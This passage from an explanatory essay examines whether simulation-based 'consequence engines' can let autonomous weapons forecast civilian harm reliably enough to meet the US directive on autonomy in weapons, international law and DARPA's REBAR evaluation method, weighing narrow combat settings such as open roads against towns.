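The directive takes a similar approach, although it does not mention simulators inside weapons. It requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses for as long as they are in service. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those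 the officials approved. Someone must also monitor changes in its surroundings and data that could cause failures.

Before development, the officials must verify that there are plans to test the weapon to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. Unintended engagements include attacks on the wrong people or objects, as well as unacceptable collateral damage. The officials must also check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. A consequence engine could help a weapon meet this requirement, and its forecasts would then need testing with the rest of the weapon.

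The directive encourages the use of simulation to test software changes. If testers used the same simulator that the weapon used for its forecasts, the test results would match the forecasts even where both were wrong. The simulated corridor runs had the same limitation. Testers would need a separate simulator and, above all, results from real trials.

### When the forecast is unreliable

If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the directive requires it to end the attack or get more input from its operator before continuing. The same response would suit a drone whose forecast has become unreliable, but the drone first has to detect the problem.

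The robot could test its simulation by comparing its recent forecasts of the pedestrians with what they then did, running two different models to see whether they disagree, or checking whether the street still matches the conditions in which the simulation was validated. None of these checks would reveal the family in the house if both models left them out.

When the drone does detect a problem, it should prefer actions it can reverse, such as waiting, moving to get a better view, or asking a person. If it cannot ask because the enemy has jammed its radio, it should not fire at the lorry, which will probably still be there in ten minutes. Holding fire is a worse default for a weapon that defends a ship against a missile ten seconds away, since people may die if it does nothing. The directive's glossary explains that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

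The enemy can also exploit a predictable refusal. If the drone holds its fire whenever pedestrians behave oddly, a few fighters in civilian clothes can protect a lorry by walking in circles. Holding fire in that case is still better than bombing a street the drone has simulated wrongly, but commanders would be under pressure to loosen the rule.

### What governments require

The directive sets no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on them. Its glossary refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so what counts as acceptable can depend on the mission.

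The senior review also exempts weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects and not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive's glossary does not define its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

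The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The update could set the missing thresholds, but it could also relax the existing rules. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interpreted this order to mean that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Senators Coons and Reed, would put requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law.

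International talks have not produced a number either. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss a text that, according to *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), could form the basis of a future agreement on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by a campaign group, counted 98 states in favour of binding law halfway through the meeting.

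The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's report of the same title (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding. The talks therefore added no duty to predict a weapon's effects to a particular accuracy. The general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply, but they set no error limit.

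### DARPA's attempt at a measure

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how well an autonomous system can handle it. The programme does not build weapons. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* describes a 24-month programme and compares its aim to technology readiness levels, the scale engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

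*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is probably a published result of this programme. It presents a test method developed partly by Kitware, one of the seven contractors, and Duality Robotics, whose software runs the simulations. Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV.

REBAR puts an autonomous system through many versions of a simulated mission, with different weather, GPS quality and numbers of bystanders. It checks up to 135 kinds of behaviour. Each check has a difficulty of up to 100, set by whichever condition, such as fog, rain or altitude, is easiest. A drone that spots a vehicle through thick fog therefore gets little credit if it was flying very low. A second number, called confidence, is the share of checks the system passed.

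Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. Across 215 versions of the mission, even in easy conditions, its confidence was low for one of the most important checks for combat use, not marking targets near civilian bystanders. The drone used a simple search program, so the result is little evidence of what better software could do, but it shows that the method can expose a dangerous weakness before anyone arms the drone.

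However, the scoring is flawed because failing a check can raise a system's score. Diller and colleagues give an example with three checks, of difficulty 30, 80 and 50. In the first run, the system passes all three and scores 30, the lowest difficulty. In the second, it fails the easiest check. The method leaves out the failed check, so the system scores 50, the lowest remaining difficulty. Its average score is 40, with a confidence of 83%. A system that passed everything both times would score only 30, with a confidence of 100%, so a commander who looked at the score alone would choose the worse system.

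REBAR also measures how a system behaves, not whether it correctly forecasts the effects of an attack. It could test a weapon with a consequence engine, but the results would depend on how realistically REBAR's own simulator moved the bystanders. To simulate people under fire realistically, REBAR would need the same scarce data as the weapon.

### Whether any combat use could meet the standard

The case for using consequence engines in combat starts with narrow settings. Vanderelst and Winfield argued that a robot's model of people only has to be as complex as the robot's job requires. Some military jobs involve hardly any civilians, so a simple model might be enough for them. The next table compares three military jobs.

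| What the forecast needs | Missile approaching a warship | Ammunition lorry on an open road | Ammunition lorry in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| People out of sight | Few or none | Perhaps some in passing vehicles | Many, in houses and schools |
| Weapon effects | Testable at sea | Testable, apart from the lorry's load | Also depend on the buildings |
| People's reactions | Hardly matter | Drivers may stop or turn | Largely determine who gets hurt |
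| Time to the outcome | Seconds | About 30 seconds | 30 seconds, then more harm as rescuers arrive |

A simulation for the warship could probably meet a strict standard of accuracy, but it would add little, because a static rule such as "intercept anything that flies at the ship this fast" would work nearly as well. A simulation would add the most in the town, where it is also hardest to validate.

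The open road is the most promising of the three. An engine could predict gaps in the traffic and choose when to attack. Engineers could test its predictions on ordinary roads without attacking anyone, but these tests wouldn't show how drivers behave once they notice the drone. Engineers could also leave a person to decide whether the lorry is worth attacking.

A second argument for saying yes is that the law does not require perfect forecasts from human commanders either. On this view, a simulation only has to predict civilian harm better than they do, much as RAID only had to beat the human staff it was compared with. No published results compare a consequence engine with commanders in this way. A mistake in the model would also affect every drone that runs it until somebody notices, whereas a commander's mistake affects the attacks that commander orders.

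Sceptics can reply that fighting rarely stays within a narrow setting. The enemy decides where to park the lorry, and has good reason to move it into the town once drones start attacking on the open road. The directive would then require a new review, but a commander in the middle of a battle might not wait for one. Many earlier combat models also went into use without good evidence that they were right. Even for robots among pedestrians, Blum and colleagues wrote that their engine was not intended as an engineering solution.

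The sceptics have the stronger case about towns, where the forecast depends most on hidden people and frightened crowds. A demanding standard looks achievable for isolated military objects, as long as the weapon can detect when conditions differ from those it was tested in.

CSIS wants the US military to start testing autonomy in its own exercises, arguing that indefinite caution carries its own risk because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. CSIS is inconsistent about Russia's progress. It says that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, but also that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself. Exercises could still provide useful data on how weapons perform, how soldiers react and how a clever opponent could make the forecast wrong, but they would provide much less on how families react when a bomb falls on their street.
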